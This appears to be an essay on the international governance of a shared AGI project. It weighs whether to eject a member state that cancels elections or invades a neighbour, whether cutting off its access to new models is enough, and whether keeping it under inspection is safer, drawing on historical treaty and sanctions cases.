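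How quickly the project regained the freedom to pause would depend on the ejected state's resources. If the state seized a fifth of the chips and progress was proportional to chips, it would advance a quarter as fast as the project. After one month, the project could then pause for three months before the state caught up. But if another country helped the state reach four fifths of the project's speed, the project could pause for only about a week after that first month.

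An outside power would have good reason to offer the ejected government chips, money and military protection in return for the weights, and the government would probably need all three. The juntas of the Sahel turned to each other and to Russia after ECOWAS punished them. Such a deal would hurt the other members more than the ejected state's own research would, since the outside power might be the rival they feared most.

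Ejecting one member could also entitle all the others to leave if an AGI project's treaty had a clause like the one Finke proposes for his limits on AI. His clause would let members withdraw if a country outside the agreement started to catch up, and an ejected state with copied weights would be such a country.

The project might also need the offender's exports. Forethought lists threats other countries could make to get the United States to accept a joint project, including withholding chips or the machines that make them, supplying China instead, and forbidding their citizens to work on American AI. An ejected member could make the same threats against the project. If the offender were the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, ejecting it could hurt the other members more than the Netherlands. Our imaginary president's country hosts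 data centres but makes no essential equipment, so it is easier to eject.

Small members would have particular trouble enforcing a trade ban against a large one. Hathaway and Shapiro describe how Antigua won a World Trade Organization dispute with the United States over restrictions on internet gambling. The arbitrator let Antigua suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property. By 2011 Antigua had not done so, partly because the sum was much smaller than it had asked for. Antigua also depended on the United States for 58% of its imports and for its security.

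### Is ejection pointless once the knowledge is shared?

Someone could argue that after the project has built AGI, a copy of the model is worth more than anything membership could add. The copy could do nearly all the work that people do, including research on better AI, so a state ejected with a copy could rebuild most of what it lost and would no longer have to obey the rules. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum came close to this view in a discussion of Forethought's report on Intelsat, saying that it would be "hard, if not impossible" to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project, and that this might be enough to make such a project undesirable.

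A reply in that discussion of Forethought's report proposed limiting membership and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. It also argued that sharing would give countries inside the project less reason to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it. An ejected state would have that reason again.

The argument is right about dangers that the copied model already poses, since ejection can't remove them. It is less convincing about everything else. If AI does most of a country's work, the country's output depends on how many copies it can run, and therefore on how many chips it has. A state that could run only a tenth as many copies as its neighbours would be poorer and weaker, even with an identical model. AGI would make chips more valuable, and the other members would control much of the supply.

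### Is losing continuing access enough?

One argument for relying on continuing access is Hathaway and Shapiro's point that outcasting works best when it doesn't require the outcast's cooperation. The members can stop sending new models and chips without entering the country. The loss also grows over time. A state might hardly notice the first missing model, but after several years it would be competing with companies and armies that had far better ones. Turkey put up with its removal from the F-35 project for seven years, then offered to give up the Russian missiles that had caused it.

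The seven-year delay is also the main objection to this penalty. A president who cancels an election or invades a neighbour gets what he wants within weeks, and he may not expect to be in office when the penalty starts to hurt. He might also find another supplier, as Cuba once did in the Soviet Union. Losing continuing access is a reasonable penalty for slow offences by governments that plan ahead, such as refusing inspections or secretly training a forbidden model. Against a coup or an invasion, it would have to be combined with sanctions that hurt sooner, such as freezing the state's foreign reserves.

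### Is it safer to keep the state inside?

Governments may prefer an offender that still admits inspectors to one that has thrown them out. Inside the project, a misbehaving member has foreign engineers in its data centres, shared records of how it uses the models and a reason to keep the others fairly happy. Ejecting it would end all of this just when the others most need to know what it is doing. North Korea left the IAEA voluntarily, but the effect was similar, because the agency could monitor little of the country's nuclear programme after North Korea expelled the inspectors.

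The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued more broadly that penalties are unlikely to achieve much. Barrett quotes their 1995 claim that the power to impose sanctions is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and probably ineffective. They thought that states mostly keep their agreements because they accept a norm of doing so.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that treaties need few penalties mainly because states avoid agreements that demand much of them. They argued that states avoid such agreements because they are unwilling or unable to enforce them. Their argument applies strongly to an AGI project, in which governments would agree not to build the most powerful technology of their time on their own. Governments that follow postal rules without the threat of penalties might still be tempted to break that agreement.

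Another result from Barrett's theory would support keeping the state inside, but it is doubtful for an AGI project. In his model, a treaty that can deter countries from leaving also deters them from cheating, because a member can do nothing worse than what it would do outside. A member that stays in an AGI project can steal the next model, learn how the project protects its secrets and vote against inspections, none of which an ejected state can do.

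The members could suspend the state's vote and its access to new models, but keep their inspectors in its data centres and let it go on using the older models and collecting hosting payments. A government might accept this if the payments were large and the way back to full membership was clear. This is probably the best the others could do about the president who cancelled his election, because he would have something to lose and they could still see what he was doing.

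Keeping a member in the project would be much harder to justify after its leader had invaded another country, because the project would be paying an aggressor and running models in data centres that his army could take over. If the other members could switch off the chips there remotely, they could eject him without giving him much new computing power. If they couldn't, they would have to choose between continuing to pay him and risking what he would do with a tenth or a fifth of the project's chips.
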